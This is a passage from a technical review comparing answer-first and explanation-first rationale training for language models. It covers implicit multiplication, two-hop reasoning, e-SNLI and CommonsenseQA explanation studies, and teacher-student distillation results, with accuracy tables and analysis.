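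| Training | 4×4 digits | 5×5 digits | 7×7 digits | 9×9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written before the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicting a teacher's hidden states | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Gradual removal of steps | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

After the written steps were gradually removed from training, the model answered 9×9 problems 11 times faster than the model that wrote its steps, which used 246 tokens per problem. So a small network can multiply large numbers without written steps, but direct training doesn't teach it to. An and colleagues' much larger models therefore probably didn't score zero for lack of capacity, although reversed digits made Deng and colleagues' task easier.

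The procedure is fragile. On 7×7 problems, training failed when the experimenters removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones and leave the network only a few positions in which to compute them. Of two runs on 9×9 problems that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. On 11×11 problems, the model still needed some of the steps written out, but with the rest removed it got over 70 per cent right at four times the speed.

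Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what a network learns when the worked steps are gradually removed during training. They trained two-layer networks on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. Networks trained with gradual removal reached 100 per cent accuracy, while those trained directly on the answers reached about 1 per cent. A 12-layer network trained directly did no better.

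The analysis uses a running sum for each digit of the answer. In 12 × 34, the running sum for the units is 2×4 = 8. For the tens it is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. For the hundreds it is 1×3 plus the carry, which is 4. Linear probes recovered these sums far more accurately from the gradually trained network than from the directly trained one. The gradually trained network's first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the products at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieved the products needed to predict each digit of the answer. This is an example of pre-caching and a very direct sign of latent derivation. The directly trained network learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned the middle four.

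Bai and colleagues then trained a network on data with no written steps, but added a loss for predicting the running sum at each answer digit. It reached 99 per cent accuracy, so a training signal for the intermediate values, where the network needed them, had been missing.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge another route in earlier work, where GPT-2 Small learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. The easy problems may have served as stepping stones. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication is inherently hard for a network. It attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a line and describes a 321-parameter model that succeeds by working on a two-dimensional grid, which a language model fine-tuned on text does not have.

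### Combining two stored facts

An arithmetic question contains all the numbers the model needs, but many rationales supply facts that aren't in the question. A model that answers first has to recall those facts from its weights and combine them. To say where someone's mother was born, for example, it has to recall who the mother is and then where she was born. Researchers call the mother in this example the bridge.

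Training on answers alone can be enough when the facts are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that contained two relevant premises and some distracting ones (*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, 2025). The model guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 per cent accuracy.

Stored facts are harder to combine. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which transformers learned to answer two-step questions after long training, but only when the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, had also been a bridge in the training questions. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so the layers that carry out the second step need their own copy of each fact. Training doesn't put a copy there for entities that never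 appear as a bridge.

Zhang and Chen invented a world of 1,000 entities in two separate halves. They trained networks on every individual fact, but on two-step sentences from only one half. They then tested the networks on two-step questions about the other half, which a network cannot answer by reproducing answers from training. A standard eight-layer transformer and two designs that reuse the same layers never exceeded 1.2 per cent accuracy, whether the loss covered only the answer or every token.

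Zhang and Chen then built networks that run the same four layers twice and, between the two runs, convert the bridge into the form it has as an input word. Two of the three variants were nearly perfect when trained with a loss on the answer alone. With a loss on every token, the better of these two averaged 78 per cent at its peak and fell to 49 per cent by the end of training, while the other scored zero. At the position where the variant that scored zero should have worked out the bridge, its training target was the next word of the question. After Zhang and Chen removed that one target, its accuracy peaked at 93 per cent on average but later fell to 6 per cent.

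Extra tokens in the loss can therefore compete with the silent computation a later answer needs. But in this experiment those tokens were part of the question, and the data contained no rationales, so it's unclear whether a rationale after the answer would have the same effect.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews analyses of a related problem in pretrained models, which retrieved the bridge correctly but often did not use it in their higher layers. Training the internal states directly seems to help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that this brought accuracy close to that of written steps on two-step questions. The method beat others without written steps by more than 20 per cent when the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts, and by 7 per cent in another version of the task.

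### What an answer-first target lacks

The successful methods all train the network to do something useful before the answer appears. Gradual removal starts from a model that can already solve the problem in writing, and each stage requires it to do only a little more of the work silently. The running-sum loss rewards the right intermediate value at the position where the network predicts the digit. Hiding the path prevents the network from producing the later points by copying. *SIM-CoT* (2025) similarly adds a training signal for each silent step and reports that this makes training more stable.

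An answer-first rationale can contain the same intermediate values, but the network can take the easier route described earlier and compute them only after the answer. The network also never goes through a training stage in which written steps come before the answer. The synthetic results are therefore evidence against the idea that placing a rationale after the answer is enough to teach a network to work through a long calculation internally before it answers.

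They don't rule it out for shorter ones. None of these experiments compared bare answers with answers followed by steps in their natural order. A direct test would make that comparison on problems that direct training solves some of the time, such as four-digit multiplication, where GPT-2 Small scored 29 per cent.

### Small models and artificial tasks

Most of these networks have well under a billion parameters, and many started from random weights. A large pretrained model may already have skills that a small network has to learn, such as multiplying two short numbers. A high score can also reflect a narrow skill. For example, Lee and colleagues' networks struggled to add numbers whose lengths did not appear in their training data. Zhang and Chen caution that their results come from a single sentence template and two-step questions.

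The tasks also leave out much of what an ordinary rationale offers. A path-star puzzle already contains every connection, so the points after the first supply no missing fact, unlike the carpet rationale. If rationales help mainly by enriching the training signal, these puzzles would show little of that benefit.

Deng and colleagues also tried gradual removal on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, but the gains were smaller and less even. Mistral 7B got 38 per cent right after training on answers alone, 51 per cent after gradual removal and 68 per cent with written steps. For Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 28, 31 and 74 per cent, so it lost almost all the benefit of writing the steps when they were removed.

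## Early comparisons with human-written explanations

Before large models could write rationales to train smaller ones, researchers paid people to write them. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for about 570,000 examples of natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In one example, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

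The workers saw the correct label before they wrote, so their explanations are answer-conditioned rationales. They first highlighted the words that mattered, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The researchers found an error rate of 9.62 per cent in a sample of 1,000.

Camburu and colleagues hoped that explanations would be harder to guess than labels. Certain words in the original data predict the label. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions, and earlier work had shown that a network reading only the hypothesis can get 67 per cent of labels right. They trained two networks on the hypothesis alone and checked the first 100 test items. The one that predicted labels got 66 right, while the one that wrote explanations scored only 6.83, counting partial credit. Learning to write explanations might therefore enrich the training signal by pushing a network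 to read both sentences properly.

### Two ways to build the system

These networks predate the practice of fine-tuning one language model on the label and explanation as a single text. In the predict-first version, a recurrent network turned each sentence into a vector, and a classifier chose the label from the combined vectors. A separate decoder then wrote the explanation from the same vectors, starting with the label as its first word. That word was the correct label in training and the classifier's prediction in testing. The loss gave the label a weight of 0.6 and the explanation 0.4. The explanation loss could change how the recurrent network encoded the sentences, but it did not update the classifier's parameters.

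This version predicted 83.96 per cent of test labels correctly. The same network trained on labels alone reached 84.01 per cent, and results varied by about a quarter of a percentage point between runs. Adding an explanation after the answer thus brought no gain in accuracy over the answer alone, a comparison the synthetic experiments had not made. One reason may be that the network could already learn most of what it needed from half a million labelled pairs.

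The explain-first version was a pipeline of two separately trained networks. The first wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and the second chose a label from that explanation alone. In the notation used earlier, the second network learned only *p*(*y* | *r*), whereas an explanation-first language model learns *p*(*y* | *q*, *r*). The second network therefore could not recover from a bad explanation. Accuracy fell to 81.59 per cent, or 81.71 per cent when the first network had an attention mechanism for looking back at individual words.

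The predict-first model's explanations were worse, however. Camburu and colleagues graded the first 100 test items by hand and judged 34.68 per cent of its explanations correct, against 49.8 per cent for the basic pipeline and 64.27 per cent for the one with attention. The predict-first figure covers only the 80 items the model labelled correctly, since an explanation for a wrong label could not be right. It would be about 28 per cent over all 100.

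The predict-first network and the pipeline differed in their settings as well as in order. The researchers chose the network's settings for the best label accuracy and the pipeline's for the best prediction of the explanations' words. Some of the trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality therefore came from this choice of settings.

### Explanations that give the label away

The pipeline worked because the explanation usually reveals the label. A classifier given only the human-written explanations predicted the right label 96.83 per cent of the time. Both the content and the form of the explanations help indicate the label. For instance, explanations of neutral pairs often follow the pattern "just because X doesn't mean Y".

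An explanation alone does not always determine the label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person". If the premise is that a woman is in the park, this sentence can explain why it entails that a person is there, or why it contradicts the claim that nobody is. Such cases were rare enough that the classifier chose the wrong label for only about 3 in 100 human explanations, compared with about 18 in 100 of the pipeline's own. Most of the pipeline's errors therefore seem to have arisen when the first network wrote an explanation that pointed to the wrong label.

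A model that explained first was so partly predicting the label in different words. Camburu and colleagues thought the pipeline gave better grounds for trusting that a correct label had been chosen for the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disagreed in *NILE*, arguing that a network trained to write the explanation of the correct label must first infer that label, after which the classifier only has to recognise the explanation's form. On this view, the pipeline resembles a system that answers before explaining, even though its explanation appears first.

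That argument assumes that the network determines the label before it starts writing the explanation. It might instead determine the label partway through the sentence, as each word narrows the choice. The 96.83 per cent figure is compatible with either possibility, because it measures how well a finished explanation reveals the label, not when the network determined it.

In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with photographs in place of the written premises. They again found that predicting first did not reduce accuracy, averaged over the three labels, while explaining first reduced it by about three points. They judged 20 per cent of the predict-first explanations relevant, against 35 per cent of those from the pipeline. A classifier that saw only the human explanations scored 90.55 per cent.

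In one example, the pipeline wrote a "just because" sentence that had no bearing on the picture, and the classifier correctly answered "neutral", which shows that an explanation's form alone can indicate the label. The low relevance scores partly reflect the data, since most of its explanations had been written for captions. In a sample of 100, only 57 per cent of the original explanations were relevant to the image.

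### Commonsense questions

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) had meanwhile obtained a large gain from explaining first. They collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Here too, the people who wrote the explanations knew the answer. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

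In the "reasoning" version, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT to write an explanation from the question and options. They then gave the explanation and each option to a classifier built on BERT, a model designed for reading text. Unlike the inference pipelines, this classifier also received the question. It got 72.6 per cent of the validation questions right, against 63.8 per cent for BERT alone.

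The gain disappeared on a harder version of the data with five options, where explaining first scored 55.7 per cent and BERT alone scored 56.7. In many of the errors, the generated explanation contained the right answer but the classifier did not use it. Training BERT with human explanations in its input and then removing them for the test scored slightly higher, at 58.2 per cent. This gives some support to the idea that training with explanations can improve answers, although BERT only received the explanations as input and never learned to write them.

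Rajani and colleagues also tried "rationalization", in which GPT saw the chosen answer before explaining it. They describe this as 6 per cent better than the best earlier model, but they report no accuracy for it in their tables. The explanations were often identical to those from the reasoning version, which GPT wrote without seeing the answer, or differed only in word order or in which option they mentioned. People who saw either kind of explanation without the question guessed the model's answer 42 per cent of the time.

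Given a human-written explanation in place of the question, a trained BERT model chose the right option 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people on a sample of 400. The model may have learned patterns in the wording that people do not notice.

### The same model in every role

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built every version from the same pretrained model, T5, which removed one confound. Their "reasoning" models wrote explanations from the question alone, and their "rationalizing" models wrote them from the question and an answer. They tested each type in two arrangements. In the serial one, a second model read the question and the explanation before answering. In the multi-task one, a single model learned to produce answers and explanations as separate outputs.

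The multi-task rationalizing model corresponds to the answer-first order, and the serial reasoning model corresponds to the explanation-first order. The table gives the accuracy of both models and the earlier systems in per cent. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study and task | Answers only | Answer, then explanation | Explanation, then answer | Did the explain-first classifier see the question? |
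|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, inference | 84.01 | 83.96 | 81.59 to 81.71 | No |
| Do and colleagues, inference from images | 72.52 | 73 | 69.40 | No |
| Kumar and Talukdar, inference | 91.49 | – | 86.22 | No |
| Rajani and colleagues, commonsense, three options | 63.8 | – | 72.6 | Yes |
| Rajani and colleagues, commonsense, five options | 56.7 | – | 55.7 | Yes |
| Hase and colleagues, inference | 88.14 | 87.98 | 87.67 | Yes |
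| Hase and colleagues, commonsense, three options | 68.84 | 68.95 | 66.74 | Yes |

Hase and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between any of their four versions and T5 trained on answers alone. They got these results with a tenth of the inference data, so having too many labels probably doesn't fully explain why answer-first training brought no gain in 2018. A version closer to that of Rajani and colleagues, in which GPT-2 wrote the explanations and BERT answered, scored 63.16 per cent on the commonsense questions, compared with 67.89 per cent for BERT alone.

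The clear losses from explaining first occur in the rows where the classifier did not receive the question. The same pattern appears in Kumar and Talukdar's own system, which generated three explanations for each pair of sentences, one supporting each label, and used a classifier to judge which was best. When the classifier received only the explanations, accuracy ranged from 84.13 to 88.11 per cent, depending on how it combined them. When it also received the two sentences, accuracy rose to about 91 per cent, within a point of the model that answered directly. Much of the accuracy lost by explaining first in these early comparisons therefore seems to come from withholding the question from the classifier.

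The advantage of explaining first in explanation quality also shrank with stronger models. In Kumar and Talukdar's version of the 2018 pipeline, graders accepted 92.47 per cent of the explanations that came with a correct label, compared with 90.44 per cent when a model answered first and a separate generator explained its choice. Answering first produced more correct labels, so it also produced more correct explanations overall, about 81 in 100 compared with 71.

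### Two meanings of a good explanation

Hase and colleagues instead graded explanations by whether they help an observer predict the model's answer, right or wrong. The observer, another T5 model, predicts that answer first from the question alone and then from the question with the explanation. The improvement in its accuracy measures the explanation's value.

An explanation that simply restates the answer would do very well on this measure. The researchers therefore separated explanations that gave the answer away without the question from those that did not. They calculated the observer's improvement in each group and took the plain average:

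LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₁ is the improvement for explanations that leak the answer, and LAS₀ is the improvement for those that do not. By the observer's estimate, human explanations leaked the answer about 97 per cent of the time for the inference task and 85 per cent for the commonsense questions.

Rationalizing models scored higher than reasoning models in both arrangements and on both tasks. For inference, the multi-task rationalizing model scored 4.34 and the multi-task reasoning model scored −15.83, while human explanations scored 4.31. The negative score means that the explanations tended to mislead the observer. A likely cause is that the multi-task reasoning model wrote its explanation without reference to its answer, the same flaw that Chen and colleagues later criticised in separate-task training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the reasoning model scored about −5 in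 two other training runs.

This ranking does not contradict the 2018 hand-grading, because a model that clearly defends a wrong answer fails a test of correctness but helps an observer predict its behaviour. A high score also does not mean that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer.

### Robustness to misleading cues

Later work again examined whether explanations would make models rely less on telltale words. Ross, Peters and Marasovic (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, concluded that training models to explain themselves can make them less robust. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned models to add a free-text explanation supporting their answers and reported that this made them more robust. Both findings concern whether to train on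 explanations, not where to put them.

### Did the explanation matter to the answer?

Most of these studies measured only whether the labels were right and the explanations were good. Two also changed the explanations. Rajani and colleagues replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, and accuracy fell from 60 to 30 per cent, so their classifier depended on the explanations it was given.

Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label. With ordinary training, the accuracy of one version of their system fell only from 91.6 to 88.1 per cent, although it could do little better than chance with no explanations at all. Putting the explanation before the answer had not been enough to make the system use its content. The system had probably learned to recognise which label an explanation was written for, then judge whether that label fitted the sentences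 it was classifying. When they trained it to prefer the right explanation to random ones for the same label, the swap reduced accuracy to 35.3 per cent, close to chance.

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) found that a model trained on e-SNLI could generate contradictory explanations, for example that there is a dog in an image and that there is no dog in the same image. Either such explanations misdescribe how the model decides, or the model decides in a flawed way, and the contradiction alone is not enough to tell which.

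Swapping explanations can't test an answer-first model, because the model gives its label before the explanation. In the stick example, a network that had merely learned to associate "empty-handed" with contradictions could give the same label and explanation as one that had derived the label. Telling them apart would take the kind of internal test described earlier for the carpet problem.

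## Distillation from a teacher model on short-answer questions

Once large language models could write rationales, researchers no longer had to pay people to write them. They could also train one model on the answer and rationale as a single text, instead of joining separate classifiers and decoders as the early studies did. In 2024, Wadhwa and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each used this approach to compare putting the rationale before and after the answer, on questions whose answer is a letter, a word or a number. In both studies, small student models usually answered better when the rationale came after the answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that answering first keeps mistakes in a student's rationale from affecting its answer.

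### Both orders against bare answers

Wadhwa and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the teacher for three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options per question and 9,741 training examples. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, with four options and 4,957 training examples. QuaRel has two options and 1,948 training examples about how physical quantities compare, such as whether sand has more or less resistance than a car park if a car gets warmer on the sand. The students were the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B.

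The researchers trained each student on answers only, on explanation-first targets and on answer-first targets. They also repeated the explanation-first and answer-first training with the words of each explanation scrambled. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Student and data set | Answers only | Explanation-first | Explanation-first, shuffled | Answer-first | Answer-first, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
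| GPT-2, CommonsenseQA | 63.11 | 67.20 | 34.56 | 70.92 | 69.56 |
| GPT-2, OpenBookQA | 60.20 | 69.71 | 41.64 | 70.26 | 70.15 |
| GPT-2, QuaRel | 59.05 | 66.27 | 32.88 | 71.04 | 70.56 |
| Phi-1.5, CommonsenseQA | 67.77 | 70.83 | 19.37 | 72.56 | 72.19 |
| Phi-1.5, OpenBookQA | 56.81 | 63.49 | 38.81 | 72.49 | 69.51 |
| Phi-1.5, QuaRel | 76.82 | 79.99 | 45.28 | 81.36 | 81.01 |
| Gemma-2B, CommonsenseQA | 68.53 | 70.61 | 25.80 | 72.64 | 71.13 |
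| Gemma-2B, OpenBookQA | 58.15 | 65.85 | 35.17 | 68.93 | 67.28 |
| Gemma-2B, QuaRel | 73.39 | 74.90 | 20.52 | 78.16 | 76.50 |

Answer-first training with intact rationales has the highest score in all nine rows. On average, it scores 8.3 points higher than training on answers alone, while explanation-first training scores 5.0 points higher. The paper gives one score for each combination and no measure of how much scores vary between runs. OpenBookQA has 500 test questions, so an accuracy of about 70 per cent has a standard error of two points, and the half-point lead of answer-first training with GPT-2 there could easily be due to chance. A lead in all nine rows is less likely to be due to chance, although the rows share test questions and rationales.

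The studies with human-written explanations had found no such gain from explaining after the answer, even on the three-option version of CommonsenseQA.

Chen and colleagues tested smaller students on more kinds of questions. Their teacher was GPT-3.5-Turbo, and their students were GPT-2 Large and T5-Large, each with under 800 million parameters. Six of their 12 data sets, listed first in the table, are arithmetic. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that usually take more than one fact to answer. Last Letter Concatenation asks for the last letters of several words joined together, and Coin Flip asks which side of a coin faces up after some people have turned it over.

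| Data set | GPT-2, answers only | GPT-2, explanation-first | GPT-2, answer-first | T5, answers only | T5, explanation-first | T5, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 12.50 | 12.50 | 13.81 | 5.92 | 3.29 | 6.58 |
| AddSub | 16.80 | 14.28 | 15.96 | 6.72 | 2.52 | 7.56 |
| MultiArith | 22.22 | 20.55 | 23.88 | 12.22 | 6.10 | 12.22 |
| GSM8K | 6.14 | 6.97 | 6.59 | 5.45 | 6.07 | 5.91 |
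| AQuA | 29.92 | 29.52 | 31.10 | 27.55 | 15.74 | 28.74 |
| SVAMP | 8.33 | 9.33 | 8.33 | 8.66 | 4.33 | 8.00 |
| *Average of the six arithmetic sets* | 15.99 | 15.53 | 16.61 | 11.09 | 6.34 | 11.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | 52.66 | 34.97 | 56.42 | 69.53 | 49.63 | 70.59 |
| StrategyQA | 63.31 | 63.61 | 63.90 | 63.46 | 58.22 | 64.91 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 2.00 | 2.66 | 4.00 | 31.33 | 21.33 | 28.00 |
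| Coin Flip | 98.67 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Date Understanding | 62.16 | 36.03 | 67.56 | 86.48 | 82.88 | 83.78 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 38.22 | 39.11 | 42.66 | 40.00 | 40.88 | 38.66 |

The GPT-2 and T5 students each did better with answer-first training on nine data sets and equally well with either order on Coin Flip. Explanation-first training was better on GSM8K for both students, on SVAMP for GPT-2 and on Tracking Shuffled Objects for T5. The answer-first student could stop after the answer, which made it at least 50 times faster on the three data sets where the researchers measured speed.

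The comparison with bare answers is much less favourable. Over all 12 data sets, adding the rationale after the answer raised GPT-2's accuracy by an average of 1.8 points and lowered T5's by 0.2. In arithmetic, GPT-2 gained 0.6 points and T5 gained 0.4. Many of these differences amount to only a few questions. For example, the MultiArith percentages fit a test set of 180 questions, of which GPT-2 got three more right with answer-first training than with bare answers.

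On the two commonsense sets, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, the average gains over bare answers were somewhat larger than on arithmetic, at 2.2 points for GPT-2 and 1.3 for T5. This fits the view that rationales mainly supply facts, since arithmetic should have gained most if answer-first training taught students to work through steps silently. The evidence is weak, though, because students this small could hardly do the arithmetic in any format. GPT-2 also gained on all four of the other data sets, but T5 gained on none of them.

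### A weak explanation-first student

The two papers report conflicting results for explanation-first training. Compared with training on answers alone, it raised the CommonsenseQA score of Wadhwa and colleagues' GPT-2 by 4 points, but lowered the scores of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 by 18 points and their T5 by 20. Most of the advantage Chen and colleagues report for answer-first training therefore comes from the low scores of their explanation-first students.

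Part of that failure seems specific to their set-up. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Distillation Helps Smaller Language Model Better Reasoning*, also trained T5-Large on rationales from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their answer-only student scored 7.5 per cent on SVAMP, close to the 8.66 in the table above, but their explanation-first student scored 32.5 per cent, against 4.33 in the table. Their teacher generated the rationale and answer from the question, while the other group's teacher had the correct answer in its prompt. Li and colleagues also discarded rationales that reached no answer. The two groups may have split the data differently as well, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

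Chen and colleagues' other results also suggest that the answer-first lead depends on the rationales and on how the student learns to use them. With a different teacher, GLM4, the T5 student's explanation-first score on StrategyQA rose from 58.22 to 62.73, and the answer-first lead shrank from 6.7 points to 0.7. They also tried SCOTT, an earlier method that adds counterfactual examples so that the student's answer follows from its rationale. SCOTT raised T5's average explanation-first score on four data sets from 31.6 to 37.7 per cent and cut the answer-first lead from 4.3 points to 0.5.

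### When the explanation opens with the answer

The explanation-first students in the other paper may actually have given the answer first. Wadhwa and colleagues prompted their teacher with two worked examples, each containing a question, its options, the correct answer and a rationale the researchers had written. They then gave it a new question with its correct answer and asked why that choice was right. All six of their sample rationales, two for each data set, begin with "The answer is", the letter of the option, and "because".

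The paper illustrates its experiments with a QuaRel question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. The rationale begins "The answer is B because" and only then mentions that bodybuilders tend to be stronger. A language model usually copies the form of the examples in its prompt, so this opening is probably common in the training data. However, the paper doesn't report how often it appears, and the rationale in its illustration of the two formats opens with a statement about friction.

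If the baseball rationale comes before the label, the target reads, in effect, "The answer is B because bodybuilders are stronger. B". A student trained on such targets has to choose the letter at the fourth word, before it has written anything about strength, and the label at the end only repeats that choice. The student therefore has to pick a letter straight from the question whether the rationale comes before or after the label. The two formats differ mainly in which of the student's two statements of the answer the researchers score.

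To the extent that the rationales take this form, we cannot tell from the experiment whether reasoning in writing would have helped these students. In that case, the student also could not have obtained the 5-point gain from explanation-first training by reasoning in writing before choosing, so it must have learned something from the rationales that improved its immediate choice. This supports the idea that rationales enrich the training signal in both orders.

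It does not explain the remaining 3.3-point difference between the orders. A student that names B and then writes thirty more words before the label can contradict itself or run on without giving a label. Scoring the first letter that the explanation-first students name would show how much of the difference arises this way. If those letters were as accurate as the answer-first students' labels, the order would not have affected what the students learned about the questions.

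Models seem to rely heavily on an answer stated in their context. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) examined experiments that corrupt parts of a chain of reasoning to find out which parts a model depends on. On GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5-3B was very sensitive to corruption near the end of the chain when the chain ended with a line stating the answer. Removing only that line, and keeping all the reasoning, reduced this sensitivity about nineteenfold. The models were given the reasoning in a prompt, so the work is only indirect evidence that a fine-tuned student copies a stated answer.

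Chen and colleagues' rationales probably took a different form, because their prompt contained no worked examples for the teacher to copy. In their samples, explanation-first students often strayed from the question, and one wrote a rationale mostly about Palm Beach International Airport. The difference in form could explain the two papers' conflicting results on CommonsenseQA. A rationale that starts with its answer does the student little harm when it comes first, while one that leads up to an answer gives a small student many chances to go wrong. Neither paper tests this directly.

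A rationale can also reveal the answer without stating it. *Prompt Order Experiment*, a project that Derek Thomas published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two orders on multiple-choice questions with up to eight options, using Mistral-7B-Instruct as the student. It also tests a version trained on answers alone and the original model without fine-tuning. The project uses one set of rationales from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another from Mistral itself, because a student may learn more easily from reasoning in its own style.

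In a sample question about what satellite technology can predict, the correct option is (c). The rationale explains why (a) and (b) are wrong, then rejects five more options, starting with (d), before naming (c). A student that writes "d" directly after "b" has already settled on (c), even though the rationale looks like a process of elimination. Moving the answer label to the end of a target therefore does not guarantee that the student makes its choice there.

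### Shuffled, masked and shortened rationales

Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the rationales to find out whether students learn from the reasoning or only from the words. Scrambling lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points when the rationale came after the answer, and by 37 points when it came first. GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA, for example, scored 69.6 per cent with scrambled text after the answer and 34.6 per cent with scrambled text before it.

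The scores for scrambled text before the answer are too low to be explained by bad reasoning. QuaRel questions have two options, so a student choosing at random would score about 50 per cent. Gemma-2B scored 20.52, so it must often have named neither option, unless it had learned to prefer the wrong one.

A related experiment suggests that missing answers are the more likely cause. The researchers replaced between 10 and 90 per cent of the words in each rationale with a mask symbol. Students trained with heavily masked text before the answer wrote long strings of mask symbols, often until they reached the output length limit. With 60 per cent of the words masked, they were less accurate than students trained on answers alone. When the masked text came after the answer, students did better than those trained on answers alone until more than about 60 per cent of the words were masked, after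 which the two groups performed similarly.

An answer-first student gives its answer before it starts on the damaged text, so it cannot lose marks for failing to finish. The difference between the two orders in these tests therefore reflects scoring more than how well each kind of student understands the questions. Comparing answer-first students with students trained on bare answers is more informative, because both answer immediately. Students trained on scrambled rationales after the answer kept about 86 per cent of the gain from intact ones.

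The researchers then looked for the words responsible. They measured each rationale token's influence on the final label in a GPT-2 trained explanation-first, using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to a network's output. They kept the 15 most influential tokens from each rationale, which averaged 36 tokens, and put them after the answer in new training targets. As a control, they used the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct option, according to Word2Vec, a standard set of word vectors. The table averages the results over the three students and three data sets.

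| Text after the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 15 words related to the correct option | 64.8% |
| Full rationale, scrambled | 72.0% |
| Full rationale | 73.2% |
| 15 most influential tokens, scrambled | 73.8% |
| 15 most influential tokens | 74.2% |

The Word2Vec row shows that neither having more text to predict nor seeing words that resemble the answer is enough to explain the result. A stricter control would use a rationale from another question, which would keep the style and vocabulary of an explanation but remove its connection to the problem.

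For QuaRel, the researchers also paid people to mark, in about 2,000 rationales, the words a reader would need to answer the question. The three students averaged 73.4 per cent with these words, 77.7 with the tokens from integrated gradients and 69.8 with answers alone. People picked only 59 per cent of the tokens that the automatic method picked. The researchers warn that how they set the task may have influenced people's choices.

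In the baseball question, the influential tokens include "body", "builders", "more", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Most of these words come from the question, but "strength" supplies the missing step in the reasoning, just as the carpet rationale supplies the fact that area is length times width. The list also includes the letter B, as one would expect if the explanation-first GPT-2 had been copying its label from the opening of the rationale.

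These results match what the enriched-signal account predicts for corrupted rationales. They are weaker evidence against latent derivation than they appear, because the questions require so little derivation. Getting from bodybuilders to a faster throw takes one intermediate idea, strength, which a scrambled rationale still contains. A student model could therefore have learned to infer strength internally before choosing an answer just as well from the scrambled text. The prediction that scrambling destroys the gain applies to problems with several interdependent steps, such as long multiplication, and none of the three data sets contains those.

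The researchers also tested whether explanation-first students benefit just from the extra computation that each written token provides. They trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before its answer. Accuracy rose up to about 11 placeholders, then levelled off and eventually declined. It never exceeded the accuracy of students trained with real rationales. The extra computation could therefore account for some of the gain in the explanation-first order, but not for any of the gain in the answer-first order, where nothing comes between the question and the answer.

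### Confidence from layer to layer

To see how the training had changed the network, Wadhwa and colleagues applied a tuned lens to the three versions of GPT-2. This tool converts the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. For questions that all three versions had answered correctly, they recorded the layer at which the probability of the correct label first rose above 0.6.

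In 80 per cent of cases, the answer-first version had passed this threshold by layer 32 of the model's 48 layers. The explanation-first version did not pass it until layer 39, and the version trained on answers alone did not pass it until layer 44. For a question about what an electric car's motor runs on, the three versions became confident at layers 27, 33 and 40 respectively.

Training with rationales after the answer therefore made the correct label easier to read from the network at an earlier stage. The student may have learned more about the subject, or it may have learned a quick association between wording and answers, since a shortcut could also settle the answer early. Finding a representation of "strength" in the layers before the label became clear would have been better evidence that the student derived the answer, but the experiment did not look for one. It also left out the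 questions that the students got wrong. If the answer-first student was just as confident just as early when it was mistaken, its early confidence would only reflect more decisive guessing.

The figure for the explanation-first version is hard to compare with the others because, when a rationale has already named the answer letter, the network only has to copy it to the final label. The layer at which it finishes copying gives no information about how it chose the answer.

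### Do rationales amplify errors?

Chen and colleagues attribute part of the answer-first gain to the rationale acting as an error amplifier. This idea is hard to reconcile with training examples that always give the correct answer first.

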